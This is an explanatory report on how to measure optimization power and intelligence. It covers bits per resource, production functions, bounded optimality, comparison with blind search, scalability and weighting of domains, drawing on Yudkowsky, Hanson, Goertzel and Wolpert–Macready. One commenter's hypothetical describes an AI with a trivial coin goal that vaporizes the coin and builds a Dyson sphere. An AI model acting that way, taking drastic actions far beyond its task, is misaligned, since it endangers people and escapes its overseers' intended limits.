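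Yudkowsky separates an object level, which contains the things that a process optimizes, such as dinosaurs and cats, from a meta level, which contains the structure of the optimization, such as natural selection in asexual populations and later sexual recombination. In these terms, the arrival of sex changed the optimizer itself. By MacKay's figures the change was large, since $\sqrt{G}$ is 10,000 for a genome of $G = 10^8$ bits. Yudkowsky also describes animal brains as having been, until recently, pieces in evolution's game rather than players. Another commenter disagreed, because females that choose their mates do some of the selecting with their brains.

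*How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), by the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, argues that evolution can learn in the sense of learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems improve with experience. If selection repeatedly favours animals whose left and right legs are the same length, it also favours genetic connections that make both legs grow together. Later mutations will then tend to lengthen or shorten both legs at once. The population has stored a regularity from its past and now produces fewer lopsided animals. Networks of genes can pick up correlations this way, much as simple neural networks do, and may generalise to combinations that selection has never acted on.

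This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that evolution has to play everything out. A population whose development reflects a regularity in its environment avoids many bad variants without testing them, as an engineer does. But it acquired that regularity through many generations of births and deaths, and the shortcut helps only while the environment resembles the past. An engineer can also reason about an environment that nobody has encountered. The difference between selection and human design is therefore one of degree, though still very large. Any measure of natural selection's intelligence would also have to specify a time, since a population with sex and a well-organised system of development searches better than the first self-copying molecules did.

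### Generations, organisms, years or energy

The ratio of bits to resources depends heavily on which resource one counts. Hledík and colleagues illustrate their bound with a sexual population of effective size 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits per generation. Such a population could in theory gain 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits in a million generations, which is about 10% of the capacity of the human genome. They think a gain this large is unlikely to have happened, because some selection is strong and some reverses earlier gains. The figures still illustrate how the ratio depends on the resource, assuming generations of 25 years and organisms that use about 100 watts, as humans do.

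| Resource | Amount used | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | $10^6$ | 600 |
| Years | $2.5 \times 10^7$ | 24 |
| Organisms | $10^{10}$ | 0.06 |
| Energy | about $8 \times 10^{20}$ joules | about $8 \times 10^{-13}$ |

Counting generations makes selection look impressive because it treats a whole population as a single step. Since the bound is proportional to population size, doubling the population doubles the possible bits per generation and leaves the bits per organism unchanged. A plant breeder who has to grow every candidate, or a programmer whose genetic algorithm has to evaluate each one, would count organisms. Counting years favours organisms that breed quickly. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through about 26,000 generations a year, so at equal gains per generation they would accumulate information some 650,000 times faster than humans.

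Selection looks worst when measured by energy, but that measure is also the most debatable. The total includes all the energy organisms used to stay alive, and a tiger has to eat whether or not selection is acting on its genes. An engineer's prototypes, by contrast, usually exist only for testing. One could instead count only the differences in reproduction that selection depends on, as Hledík and colleagues do. By that measure, selection can be very efficient. In one of their simulations, a population of 40 maintained 88 bits of information spread over 1,000 positions with reproductive differences amounting to only 0.0012 bits per generation.

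Yudkowsky's comparison of natural selection with engineers doesn't require choosing a single resource, because both sides get the same resources. It doesn't require a score of zero either, since a low positive score would support his argument equally well.

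## Two minds of 40 and 80 bits: combining optimization with resources

Yudkowsky first suggested dividing a system's bits of optimization by the resources it used, but a day later he gave a counterexample. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he imagined one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion, in the same domain and with the same utility function. Both score $4 \times 10^{-11}$ bits per operation, but Yudkowsky doubted that their designs were equally good and thought the 80-bit mind was probably the better one.

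The size of the targets supports him. An 80-bit target is about 1.1 trillion times smaller than a 40-bit target, and the 80-bit mind hit it with twice as many operations. If drawing and checking a candidate takes one operation, blind search reaches about 40 bits with a trillion operations, so the 40-bit mind may be no better than blind search. Blind search would need about $10^{24}$ operations to reach 80 bits, some 600 billion times as many as the 80-bit mind used.

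Yudkowsky's explanation is that one mind can itself be more optimized than another. When one search space seems easier than another, he prefers to ask how easy it is to find a good search algorithm for each. Random guessing is among the first methods anyone would try. A program that gets 80 bits from two trillion operations must exploit some structure in the problem, and presumably few programs do. Bits per operation measure the outcome and the effort, but not how rare such a program is.

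### Faults of the ratio

The tie is a mild fault compared with how the ratio treats very small efforts. A single random draw scores 1.44 bits on average. If it takes one operation, its ratio is 36 billion times that of either mind. If it takes a thousand operations, its ratio is still 36 million times higher. A system that does nothing also averages 1.44 bits, because its outcome comes from the baseline just as a random draw does, and since it uses no operations, its ratio is infinite.

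One could subtract the 1.44 bits expected without any optimization, so that doing nothing and making a single draw both score zero. But the best of three draws would then average 1.2 bits, or about 0.4 bits per draw, the highest ratio blind search can reach on this scale. A program that guesses three times and stops would still score about ten billion times as high as the two minds.

Dividing bits of optimization by operations used lets a mind raise its ratio by giving up early, because nearly any method gains the first few bits with little computation. Blind search needs about two more draws to get from one bit to two, but about 550 billion more to get from 39 to 40. The ratio would be fair only if each additional operation brought as many bits as the one before.

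### Production functions

Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to replace the ratio with a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of its inputs and features. A farm's production function, for example, gives the tonnes of wheat it would harvest with various amounts of land, labour and fertiliser. For a mind whose only input is computing operations, one can write

$$b = f(R, q),$$

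where $b$ is the number of bits, $R$ the number of operations and $q$ the features of the mind, such as the quality of its algorithms.

Economists distinguish the average product, $f/R$, from the marginal product, $\partial f/\partial R$, the additional output from one more unit of input. Yudkowsky's ratio is an average product. Blind search with a trillion draws has an average product of about $4.1 \times 10^{-11}$ bits per draw, but its marginal product is about $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$, some 28 times smaller. Anyone deciding whether to pay for more operations needs the marginal product.

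Hanson thought the hard part was abstraction. One has to sort many tasks into a few kinds, do the same for inputs, and then decide which inputs or features count as intelligence. His example was IQ research, which studies how people's output on various tasks changes with IQ, both when their other inputs are ordinary and when those inputs vary a great deal. He found even this hard, and it was not clear to him how to extend it to arbitrary systems.

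A production function gives no verdict on the two minds unless someone knows more than one point on each curve. The 40-bit mind might gain another 40 bits from a second trillion operations, or none. Economists often fill such gaps by assuming that output grows as a fixed power of an input. If a mind's improbability, $2^b$, grows as $R^s$, then

$$b = s \log_2 R.$$

The exponent $s$, which economists call an elasticity, is about 1.00 for the 40-bit mind and 1.96 for the 80-bit mind. Each doubling of operations would give the first mind about one more bit and the second about two. One could treat the exponent as the measure of intelligence. This agrees with Yudkowsky's opinion of the two minds, but only because of the assumed shape. If the 80-bit mind had a large store of useful knowledge and gained nothing from further operations, its exponent would be misleading.

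Yudkowsky asked whether a partial derivative was really much less naive than a ratio, since it also divides an output by a resource. This is weaker than his other replies. A partial derivative is less naive because it gives the rate of return at one point on the curve and does not assume that the trillionth operation adds as much as the first.

One difficulty concerns the output, which raises the same problem as his thousand unique memories. An AI may produce a hypothesis, a drug design or a plan for rescuing an economy, and these are not interchangeable the way tonnes of wheat are. Market prices put them on one scale, but Yudkowsky points out that a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations. Prices also cannot measure how smart a whole economy is, because that economy sets them, and a more powerful system might value the same resources very differently.

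Another reply draws on Steve Omohundro's proposal that an efficient AI should balance its resources so that moving a unit of computing power from one task to another never raises expected utility. If moving some from vision to planning would help, the AI should do so until another unit would be worth the same in either task. Expected utility then gives the AI a common unit for valuing its resources, and an observer who assumes this balance can compare alternative algorithms within the system. But suppose the observer sees a mind give up two units of processing for one unit of memory. Memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be twice as bad at using its processors. The observer cannot tell which without knowing what the mind wants and how well it pursues it, both of which the measure was meant to reveal.

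Yudkowsky also doubted that a fixed diagram of inputs and outputs could describe a creative mind, because creative minds often find ways to skip intermediate steps. A firm's production function might show how much steel a part requires, but a clever engineer could redesign the machine to work without the part. An AI or an economy might even replace money, leaving an economist who measures everything in money without a unit of account. Yudkowsky also asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund, and said that the market value of IQ reflects only differences among humans.

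Hanson accepted that a production function leaves out relevant details, but thought it far closer to reality than division. A market at least helps people group and measure inputs, he said, and Yudkowsky would have even more trouble without one. He had also allowed output to be measured in bits. This weakens the first of Yudkowsky's replies, because a drug design and a rescue plan can be compared on one scale by the improbability of their results, without prices. The problem of adding up unlike inputs remains, and it affects division just as much.

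The exchange continued on 30 October in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence in Economics*, which quotes Hanson's answer. Hanson doubted that any useful concept of intelligence could apply to such different systems, with such different goals, over so many problems, though he didn't object to looking for one. Yudkowsky conceded that it might be impossible to rank all intelligences in a single order, but defended the concept. He argued that there are vastly many ways to make steel into a truck, and a cleverer choice among them saves steel or labour. On this view, intelligence helps determine the production function, which economists usually take as given when they study a firm. The two positions are compatible, because Hanson's functions can describe what a mind does with various resources, and differences between the functions are the evidence about its intelligence, even if no single number captures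 them.

### Comparing minds at equal resources

Yudkowsky had already gone most of the way towards this position in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he said he might have to settle for a partial ordering of minds by how well they perform with the same resources. Written with production functions, a mind A ranks at least as high as a mind B if

$$b_A(R) \ge b_B(R) \quad \text{for every budget } R.$$

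A program that guesses once and stops no longer beats everything else. It averages 1.44 bits whatever its budget. A mind that has not finished its work leaves the outcome to the baseline, which also averages 1.44 bits, as long as the unfinished work does no harm. Once the mind finishes, it scores higher than the guesser, so both of Yudkowsky's minds rank above the guesser.

The ordering only partly settles how the two minds compare. With two trillion operations, the 80-bit mind is almost certainly ahead. The 40-bit mind could use the second trillion to run again with fresh random choices and keep the better result, but if its results are spread evenly over a 40-bit target, this adds only about 0.7 bits on average. It would need a far better use for the extra operations to catch up. With one trillion operations, nobody knows how the 80-bit mind would do. It might already reach 70 bits, or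 it might use most of its full run for preparation and have no result until the end. Someone would have to run it with one trillion operations to find out.

Two minds can remain unranked even when we have complete information about them. Suppose one program achieves 20 bits with a thousand operations and 25 with a million, while another achieves 5 and 60. Each is better on one of the budgets. Leaving them unranked is reasonable, because someone who needs an answer within a thousand operations should choose the first program, while someone who can wait for a million should choose the second.

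Unranked pairs become more common as the number of resources grows. Suppose we observe two minds once each, and the number of bits and the use of each resource vary independently. With one resource, the chance that one mind does at least as well as the other on both bits and resource use is 1 in 2. With four resources, such as time, memory, energy and data, the chance that one does at least as well on all five measures is 1 in 16.

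Readers of *How to measure optimisation power* considered a more direct method: put several optimizers in a room and see which is left at the end, or whose goal the room ends up satisfying. Giving them all the same resources would make this a test of intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense. The reader who proposed it noted that it works only if the ranking is robust, so that a much higher-ranked optimizer nearly always wins. Contests need not produce such a ranking, because A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, as happens among some predators and among the gene variants that make fitness cycle.

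### A fixed budget

If someone chooses one budget in advance, every pair of minds becomes comparable. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made fixed machines the basis of a theory of AI in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They objected to perfect rationality as a standard because it demands the best possible action from machines that often cannot compute it in time. Their standard compares a program only with other programs on the same machine. A program $l^*$ is bounded-optimal if

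$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E, U).$$

$M$ is the machine, $L_M$ the set of programs that can run on it, $E$ the class of environments, $U$ the utility function and $V$ the value that the program achieves. The formula has no separate penalty for computation, because a program that computes for too long acts too late, which already lowers $V$.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with an automated mail-sorting facility. Suppose one way of reading an address takes a second and is right 90% of the time, and another takes five seconds and is right 99% of the time. The quick method is better if each letter must leave after three seconds, and the slow one is better if it can wait ten. Perfect rationality gives no guidance on which to use because it ignores reading time.

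The comparison between the two minds also depends on the deadline. After a trillion operations, the 40-bit mind has achieved its 40 bits of optimization, while the 80-bit mind may have done no better than chance. After two trillion, the 80-bit mind is far ahead. Tim Tyler's complaint about unspecified time limits applies here. Some tasks set their own deadline, such as sorting mail or playing chess with a clock, but a general comparison of a person and a program has no such deadline, so any choice would be arbitrary.

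Russell and Subramanian partly address this problem. They call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on hard enough problems, it does as well as the best program when its machine is made faster by some constant factor. They also construct programs that have this property without knowing the deadline in advance. Such a program runs the best method for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, and so on, always keeping the latest finished answer. The worst moment to interrupt it is just before a run ends. If that run would have lasted 4 seconds, the program has used almost $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ seconds and has only the two-second answer. For longer runs, the finished answer always had at least about a quarter of the total time. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

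A fourfold difference in resources changes the result of blind search by only two bits. It can matter much more for a method that gains many bits with each doubling of resources, so ignoring constant factors is safer when measuring some minds than others.

Bounded optimality also classifies programs only as optimal or not. One could measure how far a program falls short of the best program for its machine, but outside simple cases nobody knows how well the best program can do. When saving time has no value in the environment, two programs that reach the same result before the deadline rank equally, even if one uses a thousandth of the available operations. The effort of finding a bounded-optimal program doesn't count either, which matters for lookup tables and anything else whose makers did much of the work in advance.

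### Subtracting a charge

A penalty can give credit for thrift without setting a budget. Muehlhauser suggests one in his footnote but leaves its form open. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed charge for each operation:

$$\text{score} = b - \lambda R,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of bits that one operation costs. A firm's profit has the same form, with revenue minus expenses in place of bits minus operations. Doing nothing no longer scores infinitely well, because nothing is divided by zero.

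The ranking of the two minds depends on $\lambda$. At $10^{-11}$ bits per operation, they score 30 and 60, so the 80-bit mind is ahead. At $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$, they score 1 and 2, and a single random draw falls between them at 1.44. At $4 \times 10^{-11}$, which is both minds' ratio of bits to operations, both score zero. At $5 \times 10^{-11}$, they score −10 and −20, so the 40-bit mind is ahead, although someone who accepted this value of $\lambda$ would prefer to use neither.

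Someone has to set a charge for each resource, so Yudkowsky's objection to market prices applies here too. A user who rents computers knows what an operation costs in money, but not what a bit is worth. Getting from 40 bits to 41 might mean a slightly better song or the last step in opening a safe. Penalties work well when the same user applies the same charges to a set of similar tasks, but less well as a definition of intelligence, because two users who pay different prices for electricity could disagree about which mind is more intelligent.

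### Averaging achievement over resources

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel put resources inside an average over many goals and environments. A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power* recommended his paper to Armstrong, and Muehlhauser's footnote also refers to it. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), Goertzel defines an agent's "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" by a formula that, leaving out the different time scales he includes, is

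$$\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,Q} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\frac{\eta(Q)}{Q}\,V_{\mu,g}.$$

Each environment $\mu$ has a weight $\nu(\mu)$, and each goal $g$ has a weight $\gamma(g,\mu)$ within it. $V_{\mu,g}$ is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal there, and $\eta(Q)$ is the probability that it uses an amount $Q$ of computing resources to do so. The formula divides the agent's achievement on each goal by the resources used on it and averages the results. Goertzel's weights can favour the goals and environments that matter in practice, and he measures breadth separately.

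If bits replace $V$, the two minds tie again and a single random draw beats them both. Goertzel measures achievement by how far the agent meets the goal, which is even less favourable to the 80-bit mind. If 40 bits are enough to meet the goal completely, both minds achieve the same, and the 80-bit mind scores half as much because it uses twice the resources. An agent that achieves 1% of a goal with a millionth of the resources scores 10,000 times as much as one that achieves all of it.

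The order of dividing and averaging matters as well. Suppose that an agent gets 10 bits on every task but uses 1 unit of resources on half of its tasks and 100 on the rest. Its average ratio, which is Goertzel's kind of figure, is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{10}{1} + \frac{10}{100}\right) = 5.05 \text{ bits per unit}.$$

If one averages first and divides afterwards, the result is

$$\frac{10}{50.5} \approx 0.2 \text{ bits per unit}.$$

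A steady agent that always gets 10 bits for 10 units scores 1 by either method. The erratic agent scores five times as high as the steady one by the average of ratios, but only one fifth as high by the ratio of averages.

Which average is right depends on how the tasks arrive. With 10,000 units and a queue containing equal numbers of both types of task, the steady agent would complete a thousand tasks and produce 10,000 bits, while the erratic agent would complete only about 200 and produce about 2,000. The ratio of averages is the right measure here. If the user can instead tell the two types apart and uses 100 units on each, the erratic agent completes 100 tasks that take 1 unit each and one that takes 100. That gives 1,010 bits for 200 units, or 5.05 bits per unit. The average of ratios thus suits someone who uses equal resources on each type of task, and the ratio of averages suits someone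 who meets equal numbers of them. A driver's average speed likewise depends on whether one weights by hours or by miles.

Goertzel's weights for goals and environments resemble how often an agent meets each one. If we interpret the weights as frequencies, the ratio of averages suits them better than his formula, which gives too much credit to agents that are very quick on a few easy goals.

### Bits above what blind search would earn

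The measures so far either treat bits and operations as if they were proportional or leave the exchange rate to the user. Blind search offers a natural rate, because it gains about one bit each time its budget doubles. One can therefore ask how many more bits a mind earns than blind search would earn with the same resources. If examining a candidate takes $c$ operations, a budget of $R$ operations pays for $R/c$ random draws, and the score is approximately

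$$b - \log_2\frac{R}{c} - 0.83.$$

This is the same as a penalty of one bit for each doubling of resources, apart from a constant that depends on $c$. It also shows the flaw in the plain ratio, which divides bits, the logarithm of an improbability, by resources that are not on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the improbability by the resources and then taking the logarithm gives $b - \log_2 R$.

The figures below are this report's own calculations, not Yudkowsky's or Hanson's. They apply the formula to Yudkowsky's two minds, using three different values for the resources needed to examine a candidate.

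| Operations per candidate | Blind search, 1 trillion operations | 40-bit mind's score | Blind search, 2 trillion operations | 80-bit mind's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.7 bits | −0.7 | 41.7 bits | +38.3 |
| 1,000 | 30.7 bits | +9.3 | 31.7 bits | +48.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 bits | +19.2 | 21.8 bits | +58.2 |

At one operation per candidate, the 40-bit mind does slightly worse than blind search. The difference means little, because blind search's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.9 bits. The 80-bit mind's lead cannot plausibly be luck, since a blind search of two trillion candidates would reach 80 bits about once in 600 billion attempts.

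The 80-bit mind scores 39 bits higher because it achieves 40 more bits of optimization and loses one for using twice the resources. Ranking the two minds doesn't require knowing $c$, the resources used per candidate, as long as both work on the same problem. Blind search, including a single random draw, scores zero on average however many resources it uses, so this measure removes the ratio's worst fault.

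However, the measure doesn't detect easy problems. Toby's program that prints ten million identical bits takes about ten million operations. Blind search would achieve only about 24 bits with that many operations, so the program still scores about 9,999,975. Comparison with blind search shows that the program does better than guessing, but not whether it was hard to think of. Correcting this would require a stronger comparison, such as the best short program given the same number of operations, and the choice of comparison would then matter, as the time limit on programs did.

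It also penalizes waste only slightly. A mind that reached the 80-bit target with two billion operations instead of two trillion would score only 10 bits more, though its user would pay a thousandth as much for computing. Comparisons across different problems also depend on how much computation it takes to examine a candidate. A chess program can examine a position in perhaps a few thousand operations, but an engineer who wants to test a bridge design has to build something or simulate it. Comparing their scores therefore requires deciding how many operations a random guess about bridges would take, and a factor of a million either way moves the score by 20 bits.

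### What additional resources would bring

The figures for the two minds don't show how either would perform with different resources. One commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* made this point and proposed scalability as a dimension of intelligence. He wondered whether a person with ten times as much memory would think even slightly better or be overwhelmed by the extra information, and whether a person could function at all with half the computing resources. A mind might work best within a certain range of resources. He suggested that a mind that scales up and down linearly, at least to some minimum, could count as superior to one that achieves more at one level but cannot use more resources or manage with fewer.

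Dividing bits by operations assumes that bits grow linearly with operations. If the 40-bit mind gained 40 bits from every trillion operations, it would reach 80 bits with two trillion. Yudkowsky's two minds could then be the same mind with different budgets, and it would be correct to give them equal ratios. On a single target, this scaling would be remarkable, because doubling the budget from one trillion operations to two would let the mind hit a target about a trillion times smaller.

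Doubling the bits by doubling the resources is ordinary on separate tasks. A mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations on one problem can spend another trillion on an unrelated problem and get 40 more, for a total of 80 bits at the same ratio of bits to operations. Problems with many nearly independent parts behave similarly. In the weasel program, a simple form of selection needs about 2,900 trials to reach the 28-character line, which is worth 133 bits. A line twice as long would be worth 266 bits and take about 6,900 trials, so the ratio falls only from about 0.045 to 0.038 bits per trial.

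The comparison with blind search depends on how the work is divided into tasks, so the score means nothing until that division is chosen. Suppose the 40-bit mind achieves 40 bits on each of two unrelated tasks, at one operation per candidate. Scored separately, it falls short of blind search by 0.7 bits on each task, or 1.4 in total. Scored as a single 80-bit task, the same work puts it 38 bits ahead, because a blind search that draws answers to both problems at once must get both right in the same draw. The plain ratio avoids this problem, which is an advantage when a system works through a long list of similar, separate jobs.

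One could measure scalability by the bits gained per doubling of resources. Blind search gains one, so a system that gains more uses its extra resources better than guessing would. But a high rate can also come from a poor start. Suppose one mind gets 1 bit from a trillion operations and 41 from two trillion, while another gets 79 and 80. The first gains 40 bits from the doubling and the second gains only one, yet the second is far better on both budgets. The commenter's preference for the scalable mind makes sense only for someone who expects budgets to keep growing. Ceilings create a related problem, because a checkers program that already plays perfectly gains nothing from a faster machine.

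Scalability is also easier to test in programs than in people. A researcher can run the same program for a thousand, a million and a trillion operations and plot how its performance changes. Nobody can give a person ten times the memory, so tests on humans can vary little more than time, tools and help from other people.

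## Deep Blue, the bee and the beaver: counting and weighting domains

A faster Deep Blue would have played better chess but still done nothing else. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in their 1997 match, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a talk on the history of computer chess. Yudkowsky remarked that if the rules had allowed any means, Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table. A kick takes very little optimization compared with searching hundreds of millions of moves per second, but Deep Blue could neither foresee nor resist it. In Yudkowsky's view, one bit of optimization is enough to flip a switch that a narrower opponent cannot flip back.

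Deep Blue was helpless partly because it had no body, and a body is a resource. But equal bodies would not have removed the difference between it and Kasparov. Even with a camera and a robot arm, its program would still have represented only pieces and squares, and nothing in it would have moved the arm to guard the power cable. Kasparov could have had the machine unplugged even with both hands tied, by asking a spectator to do it.

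The tiger is a less extreme case. Yudkowsky contrasts it with an asteroid heading for Earth, which people could deflect with a can of black paint if they had enough warning. The asteroid would not correct its course, so it isn't steering. A tiger does correct its course, but it cannot defend itself against poisoned meat. One reader objected that humans have their own poisoned meat, such as economic bubbles and opaque mortgage-backed securities. Yudkowsky replied that selling somebody a poisoned credit-default swap is more like trying to outrun the tiger, because the victim can understand the attack and fight back, if he thinks of it. Many buyers never thought of it, but people who lose money this way can find out why and change the rules, whereas a tiger that survives the meat will not work out what poison is.

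Yudkowsky attributes little or no intelligence to Deep Blue, the bee and the beaver, because their performance in one domain doesn't show how they would cope if the problem changed.

A system with a narrow goal can have broad abilities. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power its checks that the coin is gone. It scores slightly less than one bit, because the coin would have failed to come up heads slightly more than half the time anyway, even though the AI has mastered physics, engineering and astronomy. Adding up what a system achieves toward its own goals would miss this breadth, so a test of breadth has to give the system goals in each domain.

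### What counts as one domain

Bits add over independent tasks, so if Deep Blue scores 40 bits in one game of chess, it scores 4,000 in a hundred games. A craftsman who scores 30 bits in each of a hundred different crafts has 3,000. A plain sum therefore ranks Deep Blue above the craftsman if it plays enough games.

Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed this with a puzzle that has eight possible states. A machine that always solves it scores 3 bits after one round and 6 after two, and the commenter found it strange that using a solver should make it more powerful. He proposed averaging over expected outcomes, which also removes a lottery winner's credit for luck, and calling the running total "optimization pressure exerted". If the machine usually reaches the best state but reaches the second-best with probability $p$, its power is $3 - p$ bits however often it runs.

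A measure of intelligence should therefore average over repetitions of one task but increase with each new domain. This requires a rule for when two tasks belong to the same domain. Defining a domain as a class of problems that share a structure doesn't provide that rule, since any two problems share some structure. Chess and Go are both two-player board games with no hidden information, but their rules and good strategies have little in common.

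The reader who had compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks suggested measuring optimization power over a whole class of search spaces. The program that searches the entire range scores higher than the hill-climber on average across all landscapes of a given size, because the hill-climber gets stuck on minor peaks. This makes comparisons within a class fairer, but someone still has to decide which search spaces belong to the class.

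Program length could set the boundaries between domains. Two tasks would belong together to the extent that a program for one needs only a short addition to handle the other, as with playing White and playing Black. If the shortest good chess program took a million bits, the shortest good Go program another million, and the shortest program for both 1.2 million, the two games would count as 1.2 domains. But nobody can compute these lengths, and the rule needs a time limit, because without one a short program that searches every line of play handles both games, and they would count as a single domain.

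If tasks counted as one domain whenever a system's skill at one brought skill at the other, a human engineer would get credit for fewer domains because he sees connections between them. Hives and dams would be separate domains for the bee but partly one domain for the engineer, who can put a honeycomb structure into a dam.

### A lead that reverses

The way domains are divided can determine which agent scores higher overall. For example, agent A might score 40 bits in chess, 40 in Go and 5 in engineering, while agent B scores 20, 20 and 30.

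| Way of dividing the tasks | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go and engineering | 85 | 70 |
| Board games (averaged) and engineering | 45 | 50 |
| Chess, Go, bridges and dams | 90 | 100 |

Neither agent's performance changes between the rows. The last row assumes that each agent does as well at bridges as at dams. A leads by 20 bits in each game and B by 25 in engineering, so A is ahead only if the games together carry more than 1.25 times the weight of engineering. Merging or splitting domains implicitly sets that weight.

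Adding raw bits also weights domains unequally, because some domains allow more bits than others. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post placed domains on a spectrum from fair roulette, where skill changes nothing, through blackjack, where it helps slightly, to chess and Go. Roulette adds nothing to anyone's lead, while a list that included Toby's ten million identical bits would rank a program that prints zeros above every living engineer. Scores therefore need a common scale before anyone adds them, such as a share of the best known result in each domain, and the choice of scale also affects the ranking.

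### No free lunch

Counting every possible problem equally would avoid the need to choose. But Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that under this rule no search method comes out ahead. They consider a finite set of candidates, each with one of finitely many values. A problem $f$ assigns a value to every candidate. A search method $a$ picks a new candidate at each step, using only the values it has already seen, and $d_m$ is the list of values it has found after $m$ different candidates. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

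$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Averaged over all problems, then, every method is equally likely to find any given list of values, including a good one.

Three boxes in a row are enough to show why. Each box holds a coin or nothing, which makes eight possible arrangements, and a searcher may open two boxes. Writing 1 for a coin and 0 for an empty box, from left to right:

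| Arrangement | Opens left, then middle | Opens left, then right |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | nothing | nothing |
| 001 | nothing | coin |
| 010 | coin | nothing |
| The other five | coin | coin |
| Successes | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Each strategy wins in one arrangement where the other loses. Choosing the second box after looking in the first does no better, because finding the left box empty gives no information about the other two. Of the four arrangements with an empty left box, two have a coin in the middle box and two have one in the right box.

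The tie disappears when the arrangements follow a pattern. Suppose each box matches its left-hand neighbour nine times out of ten, and the left box is as likely to be full as empty. Opening the left and middle boxes then finds a coin 55% of the time. Opening the left and right boxes finds one 59% of the time, because when the left box is empty, the middle box is more likely to be empty than the right one. Wolpert and Macready say that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the probabilities of the problems it meets.

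The theorem shows that no method beats all others on an equal average of every possible problem. On that average, climbing uphill is no better than going downhill at finding a peak. The theorem still allows some methods to be better than others on the problems people actually have. It also doesn't cover computing time, since Wolpert and Macready count only how many different candidates a method examines. Two methods with equal results can need different amounts of computation, so if the average covered every possible problem, the method that computed least would be the most intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition.

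Yudkowsky's remark about heat baths extends the same idea to whole universes, though as an analogy and not as part of the theorem. A method can beat guessing only where there is some regularity to use. Humans find that regularity in what he calls "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", where they learn new domains by observation, much as a beaver might learn to chew a different kind of wood. If he could write out a person's prior, meaning the probabilities the person implicitly gives to possible worlds before seeing evidence, he could say more exactly in which universes that person would do well.

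On this account humans are also specialists, but their specialty includes the beaver's. Their ability is uneven even within their own specialty, and Yudkowsky notes that they are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any general intelligence with limited resources must combine general principles with structures that fit the tasks and environments in which it arose.

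*Extended Intelligence* (2022) goes further, arguing that because agents adapt to particular contexts, there is no "general task" on which to test them and nobody can compare their intelligence across contexts. On this view, IQ tests measure a disposition to do well on tests in classroom-like settings. The no-free-lunch theorem supports part of this, since all search methods perform equally well on average if generality means counting every possible problem equally. But we can still compare agents once we state which problems count and how much, and the paper itself allows for a notion of generality that is "somehow qualified".

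### Choosing the weights

Whether agent A or agent B leads depends only on engineering's share of the total weight. B leads if that share is more than four ninths, about 44%, and A leads if it is less.

If the three domains are weighted equally, engineering gets a third of the weight and A wins. This rule is not neutral, because whoever drew up the list of domains determines the result. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, which would also favour A, since the rules of Go fit on a page, unlike the physics of bridges.

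Weighting by frequency gives more weight to the kinds of problems that come up more often. Engineering problems are far more common than tournament games, so B would probably win. Goertzel's weights for goals and environments can work this way. But frequency depends on whose life one samples. A beaver rarely meets a problem it cannot solve, so it does very well if problems are weighted by how often they come up in its own pond. Weighting by frequency also gives almost no weight to rare, high-stakes problems, such as deflecting an asteroid.

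Weighting by importance, as Muehlhauser suggested, corrects for that. B wins again for anyone who cares more about bridges than about board games. The resulting score measures how useful a system's abilities are to the people who set the weights, so people with other concerns could rank the same two agents the other way round without either side being wrong. The AI researcher François Chollet openly accepts this dependence. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) ties any measure of intelligence to a scope of application and concludes that general AI should be compared with humans and start from similar prior knowledge, without claiming to have found the one true definition.

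Weighting domains by frequency or by importance seems to suit Yudkowsky's purpose better than weighting them equally, because his disputes with Hanson were about what machines would do in this world.

### Sums, minimums and thresholds

Even after the domains and weights are settled, there are several ways to combine the scores. A third agent helps show how these methods differ. It is a specialist like Deep Blue, with 100 bits in chess and none in Go or engineering.

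| Rule | A (40, 40, 5) | B (20, 20, 30) | Specialist (100, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 85 | 70 | 100 |
| Minimum | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Domains with at least 15 bits | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Domains with at least 35 bits | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | 14.9 | 14.4 | 10 |

The sum ranks the specialist first, which contradicts Yudkowsky's judgement of Deep Blue. When scores are added, great skill in one domain can make up for having none elsewhere, so a specialist with enough bits in chess would outrank any all-rounder.

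Taking the minimum, which scores an agent by its weakest domain, goes to the other extreme. It ranks the specialist last, and listing the same strength twice doesn't raise the score. But a single domain in which everyone fails gives every agent a score of zero, and a long enough list will always contain one. Humans would also score zero if the list included felling trees with their teeth, as beavers do.

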